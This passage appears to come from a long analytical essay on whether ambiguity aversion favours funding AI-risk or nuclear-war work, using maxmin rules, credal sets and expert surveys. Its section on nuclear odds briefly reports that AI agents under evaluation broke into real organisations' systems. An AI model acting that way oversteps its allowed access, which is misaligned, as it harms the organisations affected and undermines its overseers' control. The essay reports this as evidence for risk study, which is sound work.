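If both donors choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so the number of lives saved is certain. It is 10 with the 50/50 urn and 10.5 with the unknown urn. Each donor avoids ambiguity about their own contribution by choosing the 50/50 urn, but together they save fewer lives whatever colour comes up. Greaves and colleagues call this *collective defeat of goodness*.

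Something similar could happen in research funding. Suppose one approach to making AI safe works if some unsettled claim about neural networks is true and fails if it is false, while a second approach does the reverse. If two funders each back one of these approaches, one project is bound to succeed. If each funder instead avoids the ambiguity by insisting on a project with known odds, they might do less good between them.

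The argument against difference-making ambiguity aversion then runs as follows.

1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat of goodness.
2. Difference-making ambiguity aversion can lead to it.
3. So difference-making ambiguity aversion is not truly benevolent.

Strong collective defeat occurs if, in some situation where everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, every Nash equilibrium is certain to turn out worse than some other combination of choices the group could have made. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which nobody would want to change their own choice given what the others do.

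The premise about ambiguity aversion holds in the urn example. Each donor's contribution is the same whatever the other does, so both stick with the 50/50 urn. Telling them about the better combination doesn't help, because each donor's contribution would still be ambiguous after the switch. The definition assumes that people share a single set of probabilities, but these donors share a credal set, so it needs a small adjustment.

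Donors who were averse to ambiguity about the total number of lives saved would do better. If one chose the unknown urn, the other would want to choose it too, because the ambiguity in their two bets would cancel out. They might still both choose the 50/50 urn if each expected the other to, but they could easily avoid this by talking beforehand.

The premise about benevolence is harder to defend, because well-meaning people can get bad results together for many ordinary reasons. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. Greaves and colleagues answer that false beliefs cause the bad result in such cases, whereas in the urn example the only cause is the donors' concern with their own part. They add that benevolence counts as a virtue because people who have it tend to bring about good results, and that this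 should remain true when many people have it.

This answer has some force, but one of Greaves and colleagues' own examples causes trouble for it. Two people who care only about how the world goes, but differ in how much they dislike risk, can also end up with a combination of choices that is certain to be worse. The definition counts this as strong collective defeat, so Greaves and colleagues must either deny that both people are truly benevolent or change the definition to exclude such cases. They accept that the argument is not conclusive.

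In a talk with the same title as the paper, *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves pointed out that the better result requires both people to act differently, which neither can bring about alone. A person's motives are not obviously at fault just because they would work badly if someone else shared them.

That doubt doesn't help a single funder who makes several grants and assesses each one separately. She could make both bets herself, choose the 50/50 urn each time, and save 10 lives when she could have been sure of the larger benefit. She can avoid this by assessing the difference her whole portfolio makes. Two funders could do the same by pooling their money and caring about the difference they make together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two, and if it grows to include everyone, concern for making a difference becomes ordinary concern for the world.

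### Why the case against risk aversion is stronger

Difference-making *risk* aversion is a dislike of risk in how much difference one makes, even when the odds are known. It is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion because the two often favor the same choice. A donor may avoid extinction work because it will almost certainly achieve nothing, or because she can't tell how likely it is to achieve something. Only the second reason concerns ambiguity. In her talk, Greaves illustrated the feeling behind it with a donor asked how much her AI safety grant changes the probability of doom: "I kind of feel like I'm making a number up".

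Greaves and colleagues give an argument against difference-making risk aversion that involves only one person. A fair coin flip determines how good the world will be, and she can choose between two ways of improving it. The table gives one version of their example.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Her difference if heads | Her difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | 0 | | |
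| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A guarantees her a difference of 10, so a person who is averse enough to risk in her own contribution will choose it. But both options give an even chance of a world worth 10, and otherwise the world is worth 20 under A and 21 under B. B therefore *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of goodness and a better chance of reaching 21. It is hard to see how someone who cared only about the world could choose A.

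Ambiguity aversion does not lead to this mistake. An ambiguity-averse person who is neutral about risk knows the odds of a fair coin, so she compares expected differences of 10 and 10.5 and chooses B. More generally, she chooses B under the alpha-maxmin rule whenever B stochastically dominates A under every assignment in the credal set. B's expected value is then higher under every assignment. Subtracting what would have happened anyway takes the same amount from both options, so B's smallest and largest expected differences are both higher than A's.

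The case against difference-making ambiguity aversion therefore rests on collective defeat alone, so Greaves accepted in her talk that the attitude may be easier to defend than difference-making risk aversion. Even if the argument from collective defeat succeeds, it shows only that the attitude is not a form of pure benevolence, and people may have other good reasons for what they do.

### Reasons to care about one's own difference

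One such reason is the wish to live a meaningful life. A donor who saves hundreds of children by paying for bednets has done something significant, while one who gives the same amount to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues think this wish plausibly explains many donors' preferences, and they do not say that acting on it is always wrong.

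They do think it is unstable. Most of these donors wanted to find meaning *through* helping others. If they learn that their way of choosing can make things worse for the people they meant to help, it seems odd to think that choosing this way still makes their lives more meaningful. This is a good reply to a donor who wants only to be benevolent. It is less effective against one who knowingly wants both to improve the world and to have played a real part in doing so, and who would accept a slightly smaller improvement in order to have played that part.

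The attitude isn't always about oneself, either. People also object when someone else moves a large grant from a proven programme to a speculative one, even though the grant's success wouldn't make their own lives more meaningful. They may think that people who control scarce resources owe those who could have benefited a reasonable assurance that the money will do some good.

Accountability gives institutions a related reason to prefer measurable effects. A foundation that spends other people's money has to explain what it achieved, and measurable effects make it easier to check a programme for waste or self-deception. Such checks can benefit the world as well as the foundation, since staff who cannot tell whether their work succeeds may continue useless work for years. But a foundation cannot show a donor that a grant prevented a nuclear war. Nuclear and AI work can both offer only intermediate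 results, such as a signed agreement or a test that detects dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Accountability therefore favours projects with visible results within each cause more clearly than it favours nuclear work over AI work.

A more practical defence is that people usually know more about their own effect than about the total value of the world. A donor can estimate how many bednets her money buys, but she can hardly add up all the happiness and suffering that exist without her. This is a sensible reason to work with differences when the total is impossible to estimate. It is a weaker reason when she is ranking two threats to human survival, because she can roughly compare whole outcomes using only the probabilities she was already using.

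### What counts as doing nothing

Any rule about the difference one makes needs a point of comparison. Doing nothing might mean leaving the money in the bank for a private donor, but renewing last year's grants for a foundation that must spend its budget every year. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it is clear what doing nothing means, and note that if it isn't, this alone counts against preferences that depend on the comparison.

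The ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the funder in the invented case must put her whole unit into one programme, uses the maxmin rule, and allows for both catastrophes.

| What counts as doing nothing | Smallest difference from choosing AI work | Smallest difference from choosing nuclear work | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the money unspent | 0.00098 | 0.0005 | AI first |
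| Renewing a nuclear grant | −0.019 | 0 | Nuclear first |
| Renewing an AI grant | 0 | −0.895 | AI first |

A funder who is averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes, measured against what she normally funds, will keep funding the same cause. If she normally funds nuclear work, moving the money to AI might be a mistake, because AI risk could be 0.1% and nuclear risk 2%. If she normally funds AI work, moving the money to nuclear might be a far worse mistake, because AI risk could be 90%. Two funders with the same evidence and values but different past grants would disagree permanently, even though those grants have no bearing on which danger deserves the money. Aversion to ambiguity about the whole outcome avoids this problem because it has no baseline.

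She could instead compare the two programmes directly and ask how much worse each might be than the other. The minimax regret rule does this and favours AI work here, because 0.895 is much larger than 0.019. Greaves and colleagues doubt that direct comparisons capture what people mean by making a difference. They add that combining such comparisons with risk aversion can produce cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

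### Rethink Priorities' estimates

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, calculates how several attitudes to risk and ambiguity affect the value of different causes. The report includes two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, defined by their odds rather than by the catastrophe they address. The risky project has a larger expected effect than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to make things worse.

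The table gives scores for these projects and for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. It uses the version in which the benefits of reducing existential risk last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. Each score is a power of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value for every $1,000 spent, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000 units. The units vary with the attitude, so scores are best compared within a row.

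| Attitude | Risky project | Conservative project | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no aversion | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate aversion to the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower ambiguity aversion about the difference made | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Higher ambiguity aversion about the difference made | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate risk aversion about the difference made | −5 | −3 | 1 |

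Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst states of the world still ranks both existential-risk projects far above bednets. But both projects rank below doing nothing for someone who is moderately risk averse about the difference they themselves make. In the model behind this second ranking, a project makes a difference only if it actually prevents a catastrophe, so one that slightly reduces the probability of catastrophe will likely count as a failure.

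Rethink Priorities offers a test for people unsure how averse they are. They choose between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. An expected-value maximiser takes the gamble if its chance of success is more than 1%. According to the model, someone who needs a chance of at least 3% should fund none of the existential-risk projects.

Ambiguity aversion has a more selective effect. The model for it scores a project by how far it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, with extra weight on the less favourable estimates of that reduction. The conservative project keeps its score of 4 at both levels of aversion, while the risky one falls from 5 to −5. Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes therefore counts against work that may raise the risk, but not necessarily against existential-risk work in general.

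Rethink Priorities also combined aversion to the worst states with a higher level of ambiguity aversion, which gave the risky project a score of −4. The quantities being combined appear to be the changes that a project makes compared with doing nothing. If so, the added ambiguity aversion is still the difference-making kind, and the score does not show that concern for the whole outcome counts against risky work.

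The numbers deserve little weight. Rethink Priorities describes many inputs as guesses or considered judgments and warns readers not to treat the results as its final view of existential risk. The calculations also don't directly compare AI risk with nuclear war, since either cause could contain projects of both types. A campaign to cut one country's arsenal might be riskier than research on detecting deception in AI systems, if the cuts could weaken deterrence. A funder who is averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes would then have a reason to prefer the AI project, even though the probability of AI catastrophe is more ambiguous than that of nuclear war.

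## How wide are the ranges, and which estimates belong in them?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from about one in a million to more than 70%. Estimates for extinction from nuclear war differ by even larger factors, but typical ones are below 1%. The maxmin rule depends on absolute differences in probability rather than ratios, so it generally ranks AI as the greater risk when the outcome is extinction. The comparison is much closer for disasters that kill tens of millions but leave most people alive. In both cases, the ranking depends on the highest probability the chooser includes in her credal set.

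### Estimates for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the newest large survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had described the panel as 339 people from industry, academia and elsewhere. The experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

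The estimates depend even more on the severity of the disaster than on the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figures were 1% and 5% in the two scenarios. A journalist could therefore report either 1% or 62% as the panel's probability of an "AI disaster".

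The same care is necessary with a study publicised by the University of Queensland (2026), in which experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, all of which fall far short of extinction.

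The highest estimates come from people who already worry about existential risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their median was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. A month later, 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes unimpeded, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These attendees were not a random sample of any wider population.

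A broader 2023 survey of AI researchers was also criticised for its wording. Half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom. Another complaint was that only a handful of people had faced the extinction questions, but the organisers explain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nearly everyone who took the survey did. That settles how many researchers answered, but not Dietterich's concerns about who would agree to take part and how the wording would influence them.

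Older figures show the lower end of the range. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. One reader tabulated the answers, leaving out seven people who had answered exactly zero, and found a 5th percentile of about one in a million and a 95th percentile of 37%. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 10% from AI and about one in six from all causes. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, his total was 16 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes, though Ord also counted disasters that would leave survivors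 without a future worth having.

### Estimates for nuclear war

"Nuclear risk" can mean the use of a single weapon, a war that kills millions, or human extinction. Experts give very different probabilities for each. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separate questions in its 2022 tournament about a weapon killing more than 1,000 people, nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction.

The newest survey covers only the use of a nuclear weapon. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, surveyed in November and December 2025, expect a state or terrorist group to use one within ten years. The 22% is the share of respondents who expect this, not the probability that it will happen. If all 447 had put the chance at 40%, the share expecting it might have been zero.

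The best source on nuclear catastrophe is still the survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Participants estimated the probability that by 2045 incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The table sets their results beside those of the 2022 tournament.

| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median | Middle half of answers |
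|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the US public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 2045 | 10% | 1% to 35% |
| 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 8% | |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 4% | |
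| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.55% | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.074% | |

On the 2022 medians, the experts gave a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity about a 1 in 15 chance of going on to kill everyone, while the superforecasters gave it about a 1 in 54 chance.

The choice of outcome can reverse the ranking even for someone with no aversion to ambiguity. For extinction, both groups in 2022 thought AI about five times as likely a cause as nuclear war, so with equal proportional cuts an expected-value maximiser who trusted either of them would fund AI work. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity, the nuclear experts' 8% is four times the AI panel's 2026 figure of 2% for slow progress, but a little below its 10% for rapid progress. (The two numbers come from different people. In the rapid scenario the AI panel gave 15% for such a disaster from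 any cause, which leaves only about five points for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.)

### Is nuclear war the better-known risk?

There is little history from which to estimate the odds of nuclear war, although the discounting view assumes that this history makes those odds better known. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that states have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, and that we may learn little even from that one, since Japan did not know the weapons existed and so could not have been deterred by them. Later crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible are too few for forecasters to learn how accurate their forecasts are.

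Eighty years without nuclear war rule out few estimates of the risk. If the chance of war were the same number *r* every year, the probability of eighty peaceful years would be (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which falls below one in twenty only when *r* is above about 3.7%. Someone who rejects only values of *r* above that threshold must therefore allow for annual risks of up to 3.7%, and so for a chance of nuclear war of up to 53% over the next twenty years. The record does rule out a war every decade or so, but it is compatible with nearly all the experts' estimates.

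Expert judgment does not narrow the range much. In 2024 Carnegie researchers held three workshops with 36 subject experts and skilled forecasters, who read about invented crises involving North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated how likely it was to escalate from one stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one of the China scenarios, the highest estimate of the chance of all-out nuclear war was about 10²⁰ times the lowest. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a typical wait of eleven seconds for all-out war, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Expertise made no difference to how high or low people's estimates were.

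The gap arises partly because participants had to multiply the probabilities of several steps. Someone who thinks each of five steps has a 10% chance of leading to the next gets one in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who says 1% for each step gets one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie researchers doubt that the very smallest figures differ meaningfully from each other, but they think that one in 100,000 and one in ten billion reflect different beliefs.

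Nobody has any record at all of the step from nuclear war to extinction. Estimates of it rest on arguments about how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, how far harvests would fall, and whether scattered survivors could recover. One forum analysis puts the annual risk of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Its author multiplied three numbers:

1. a 1.31% annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war;
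2. a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot grow enough food;
3. a one-in-a-million chance that the famine ends in extinction.

One estimate starts by multiplying several numbers. The first comes from a forecasting site and is close to the historical frequency of one year with nuclear attacks in 79. The third has the largest effect and the least support, since it was chosen because mammal species typically last about a million years. The product is about 5.5 in ten billion. The next step is to take the geometric mean of this product and a much lower figure derived from the death tolls of past wars.

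The superforecasters' median of 0.074% by 2100 is nearly one in 100,000 a year, or about 1.6 million times the forum figure. The experts' median is about 12 million times the forum figure. Such large differences between careful people's estimates suggest that the risk is not well known. The forum author also thinks AI is far more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, although his figure for AI is only 0.001% a year.

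So the discounting view's premise that nuclear odds are better known is fairly weak for the onset of nuclear war and false, or close to it, for nuclear extinction. AI catastrophe has no observed frequency either, because none has happened. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations. Such incidents give researchers actual behaviour to study, but researchers can't derive a frequency of catastrophe from them.

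### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

Whether the nuclear range is wider than the AI range depends on how one measures width. For nuclear extinction, the table uses the forum figure, extended over 75 years, and the median nuclear expert's estimate. It uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 2022 tournament for AI. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of statistics.

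| Extinction by 2100 through | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.00000004% | 0.55% | 12 million | 0.55 |
| AI | 0.0001% | 37% | 390,000 | 37 |

By ratio, people disagree more about nuclear extinction. By difference, they disagree far more about AI.

Expected value depends on absolute differences in probability. If the world is worth 100, cutting the risk from 0.1% to one in a trillion, a drop of nine orders of magnitude, raises its expected value by only 0.1, while cutting the risk from 37% to 27% raises it by 10. The maxmin rule, the alpha-maxmin rule and the smooth model all work from expected values, so a dispute between one in a thousand and one in a trillion hardly affects their results. The Carnegie participants who were twenty orders of magnitude apart differed by only about nine percentage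 points, since a typical wait of eleven seconds implies a chance of roughly 9%.

This helps the precautionary view, which depends on the evidence leaving open much higher probabilities for AI, not on how low the nuclear range goes.

Orders of magnitude matter to someone with difference-making ambiguity aversion, because with proportional cuts her maxmin ranking depends on the lowest probabilities she admits. In the invented case, her ranking put nuclear work first by five to one if she ignored the other catastrophe. With the low estimates in the table, it puts AI work first by about 2,000 to one, because the lowest figure for nuclear extinction is so much smaller. If she also admits the estimates of the seven people who gave AI a probability of exactly zero, AI work might achieve nothing, and nuclear work comes first again. An estimate at the bottom of the range then determines her ranking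 as arbitrarily as one at the top does under the whole-outcome rule.

### The most extreme estimate

The whole-outcome maxmin rule uses only the worst probability assignment in the credal set. The next table varies only the highest admitted probability of AI catastrophe. The highest admitted probability of nuclear catastrophe stays at 2%, as in the invented case, which is nearly four times the median expert's estimate for nuclear extinction. Each unit of effort removes 1% of whichever risk it goes to.

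| Highest AI figure admitted | Where it comes from | Ranking under maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | Nuclear first, about 5 to 1 |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | AI first, 1.5 to 1 |
| 37% | 95th percentile in the same tournament | AI first, 29 to 1 |
| 95% | Highest answer among the 59 specialists in 2026 | AI first, 931 to 1 |

A single respondent is responsible for the whole difference between the last row and whatever the ranking would have been without her. (Her figure also covers disempowerment and causes other than AI, so even its place in the table is doubtful.)

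Something similar happens in ordinary expected-value reasoning about the long-run future. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario someone gives any credence tends to determine her estimate of how many people will ever live. A 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to that estimate. But if she thinks the scenario far-fetched, she can cut her credence tenfold, and its influence falls tenfold too. Maxmin allows no such adjustment, because an estimate has no effect unless it is in the set, where it may determine the whole result. Most of the real disagreement about AI and nuclear war under this rule is therefore about which estimates to include in the set.

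### Admitting every expert

The simplest policy is to include every expert's estimate. This is awkward for maxmin, which relies on the highest estimate of a risk, because surveying more experts can raise that estimate but never lower it. A funder who commissioned a larger survey would tend to become more worried about AI even if the new respondents were, on the whole, less worried than the old ones.

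She also has to decide who counts as an expert. She could compare track records, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions had short horizons, and doing well on them may be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction by 2100.

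An expert may also have a range in mind rather than a single figure, and collecting one number from each expert misses that part of the ambiguity. A better method would collect a credal set from each expert and then combine the sets.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon 2016) models a society in which each person has her own values and her own credal set. One option is unambiguously better for her than another if it has a higher expected value under every probability assignment in her set. The paper's stronger principle is that society should prefer an option whenever it is unambiguously better for everyone. If people's values differ enough, society can obey this principle only by using assignments that are in everyone's set. Otherwise two people with opposite values might both welcome a gamble because they hold incompatible beliefs about it, and no shared belief could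 justify the gamble.

The weaker principle applies only where people have the same values regarding the options. It allows society to use any assignment from anyone's set, as well as mixtures of these assignments.

Suppose a sceptic's range for AI risk runs from 0.1% to 3% and a pessimist's from 2% to 90%, and both put nuclear risk at no more than 2%.

| Combined set | AI range | Ranking under maxmin |
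|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2% to 3% | AI first, 1.5 to 1 |
| Everything either admits | 0.1% to 90% | AI first, 441 to 1 |

If the sceptic stopped at 1%, the ranges would not overlap, and the stronger principle would be impossible to satisfy. Such a gap is realistic. In a debate exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute organised, sceptics gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a concerned group gave 20%. Neither side moved much towards the other, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

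People who disagree about AI mostly agree that human survival is good, so the weaker principle suits the ranking question better. But it sets only an outer limit, so society may use the full range from 0.1% to 90% or some narrower part of it.

### Mixing in the worst case

Another approach starts from a reference estimate and concedes that it may be wrong. The chooser gives a share of her belief, say 20%, to the possibility that her estimate is worthless, and lets the probability be anything at all in that case. Statisticians call this *contamination*. If the reference estimate is 5%, the highest probability in the resulting set is

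0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%,

and the lowest is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%.

This keeps the top of the range well below 100% without anyone having to judge particular experts, but the top then depends almost entirely on the share. A sceptic whose reference estimate is only 0.5% still reaches 20.4% with the same share. If the chooser also applies a 20% share to a nuclear estimate of 1%, she gets 20.8%, almost as high as the 24% for AI. Starting from 5% and 1%, AI work leads by about five to one without any contamination, by 1.2 to one if both estimates get a 20% share, and by 31 to one if only the AI estimate does. So she still has to decide how much less she trusts the AI figure than the nuclear one, which is what people were already arguing about.

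These calculations assume that a unit of work removes 1% of the risk even in the worst case. If nothing can prevent the catastrophe in the worst case, every option is worth nothing in that part of her beliefs, which is the same tie that certain doom produces under maxmin. The other 80% then determines the ranking, so she chooses as she would have on her reference estimates alone.

### Requiring a fit to the evidence

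A chooser might prefer to let evidence set the bounds, keeping only the probabilities that make what has happened reasonably likely. The test above applied this method to the eighty years without nuclear war. It rejected any annual risk that gave those years a probability below one in twenty, which left risks of up to 3.7%. A stricter chooser might use a cutoff of one half, which would lower the limit to about 0.9% a year, or 16% over twenty years. The top of the range therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, which the evidence doesn't determine.

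The test hardly constrains estimates of AI risk. About four years have passed without a catastrophe since chatbots came into wide use. With a cutoff of one in twenty, that excludes only annual risks above 53%. Even this limit assumes that AI put humanity at risk during those four years. Someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems can reply that the record so far is evidence only about systems that were never going to cause a catastrophe.

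A long survival record can greatly lower the upper limit on risk from natural threats. According to estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite, *Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years. By the same test, the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes together can be no higher than about 0.0015%, or 0.15% a century. New technologies have no long record from which to derive such a low limit.

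### Letting the stakes set the width

Hill's *confidence model*, set out in *Confidence and Decision* (2013), makes the width of the credal set depend on the stakes of the decision. A person may be confident that AI risk lies between 0.1% and 90%, less confident that it is below 3%, and hardly confident that it is exactly 0.5%. Her beliefs form nested sets of probabilities, and she is more confident that the truth lies in the wider ones. She acts on a narrow set when little is at stake. As the stakes rise, she requires more confidence and so uses a wider set, to which she can apply the maxmin rule.

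The numbers below are again invented.

| Stakes | AI range | Nuclear range | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% only | 1% only | Nuclear first, 2 to 1 |
| Medium | 0.1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% | AI first, 2 to 1 |
| High | 0.1% to 90% | 0.5% to 2% | AI first, 441 to 1 |

This matches how sensible people behave in other parts of life. A doctor may recommend a throat lozenge on a guess but will want to rule out remote possibilities before she operates. The model also explains how a person can think a high estimate improbable and still be unwilling to ignore it when the decision is important enough.

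It is much less clear how to measure the stakes of a donation. If they depend on the worst possible outcome, every decision about extinction, even a ten-dollar donation, has the highest possible stakes, so the donor always uses the widest set. If they depend on how much the donor's own choice could change, larger donors use wider sets. A thousand small donors would then give their money to nuclear work, while a foundation with the same beliefs and their combined budget would give it to AI. It is hard to see why the right use of the money should depend on how many donors it comes from.

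The model also assumes that the chooser can already say how confident she is in each range. A defender of the discounting view could put every AI figure above 2% into a set so wide that no real decision would require using it.

### Speculative threats

The discounting view is strongest as an argument about which estimates to admit to the credal set. Suppose somebody announces that a new particle collider has a 95% chance of destroying the Earth, and asks for money to lobby against it. If his figure enters the credal set, and a unit of lobbying removes 1% of the risk, the maxmin rule ranks his campaign above nuclear work by 931 to one, and above AI work by about two to one, even if the AI range extends to 90%. Someone else could then outrank him by announcing a 96% threat.

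1. Under the maxmin rule, a high enough estimate in the credal set determines the ranking, however poor the argument for it.
2. Anyone can construct some argument for a high estimate of some speculative threat.
3. If weak arguments earned a place in the set, speculative threats would therefore outrank nuclear war.
4. They should not outrank it, so weak arguments should not earn a place.
5. The arguments for very high probabilities of AI catastrophe are weak, so those probabilities should stay out of the set too.

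This version of the view does not claim that an ambiguous estimate is too high, so it avoids the confusion between ambiguity and low probability that weakened the simpler version. It holds that a chooser who follows maxmin must be strict about which estimates she admits, because the worst one determines her decision. The smooth model doesn't require this strictness because it lets her give an estimate very little weight, which maxmin does not. For example, giving the collider theory a weight of one in a million, with a degree of aversion of 4, would raise her effective probability by only about 0.004 percentage points.

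The reply is that excluding a high estimate requires evidence against it, not just a lack of evidence for it. Someone who caps AI risk at 1% is claiming that it isn't 3%. If she has no good evidence about AI risk in either direction, her cap is no better supported than the pessimist's 90%. Nobody has evidence that Ellsberg's unknown urn contains 70 red balls, but few people would rule that out before drawing a sample.

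There is plenty of evidence against many speculative threats. Cosmic rays with more energy than any collider produces have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them, so the collider figure fails even a lenient test of fit. The high AI estimates can't be excluded on the same grounds, because there is no comparable record of superhuman AI systems doing no harm.

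But the reply is incomplete, because some silly threats are too new or too vague for anyone to have evidence against them. For example, the claim that an untried experiment will wake something terrible under the sea would not be ruled out. A credal set that kept everything not yet refuted would be useless for ranking anything. So an estimate also needs some positive support, perhaps a mechanism that informed people still take seriously after hearing the objections to it.

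AI risk seems to meet that condition. Even the sceptics in the debate exercise gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm meant a major fall in population, very low reported well-being or extinction. The two groups disagreed mostly about how soon and how completely things might go wrong. This supports including substantial probabilities of AI catastrophe, but gives much less support to including 90% by 2100, an estimate that few people outside self-selected groups appear to hold.

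A discounter could reply that an estimate shouldn't be included just because it is taken seriously, and that only frequencies should count. If she applied that standard consistently, she would also have to exclude the figures for nuclear extinction, because they depend on arguments about soot, famine and recovery. She would be left with only the probability that a nuclear war starts, and the historical record alone is consistent with anything from almost zero to 53% over twenty years.

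To rank nuclear work first on extinction risk, the discounting view also has to exclude many estimates. Even the median superforecaster in 2022 put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. Someone who used only those two estimates would rank AI work first under maxmin. Adding the median nuclear expert's estimate of 0.55% for nuclear war would put nuclear work first, but only if they left out the median AI expert's estimate of 3% for AI. The discounting view is stronger for wars that would kill tens of millions of people but leave most of humanity alive. A quarter of the nuclear experts in 2024 put the chance of a nuclear war killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 18.5% or higher. Someone who accepts those estimates but rejects AI estimates above 10% for a disaster of the same size would fund nuclear work.

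## Does ambiguity aversion support a precautionary principle?

Ambiguity aversion supports giving extra priority to a catastrophe whose probability is poorly known, as long as the precautions are not comparably dangerous. It does not support the stronger claim that every plausible catastrophe calls for action. Most arguments for caution about AI don't depend on ambiguity aversion, since they would also persuade someone who maximises expected value.

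The precautionary view of AI risk resembles the *precautionary principles* of environmental policy. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) date the first major use of such a principle in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted one to regulate pollution. These principles appeal to people partly because of past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which governments were slow to regulate because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

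### Three precautionary claims

People use the name for several different claims, including these:

- *No excuse*: a lack of certainty about a threat is not a reason to do nothing.
- *Trigger*: a plausible catastrophe requires action, even if nobody can put a probability on it.
- *Priority*: if the probability of a catastrophe is ambiguous, the risk deserves more priority than a best estimate would give it.

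The no-excuse claim comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. The claim is that governments may not delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. This is a weak requirement because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, a government can comply while doing nothing, provided it gives some other reason. An expected-value maximiser already accepts the claim, since she will act on a 1% chance of disaster if the measure is cheap.

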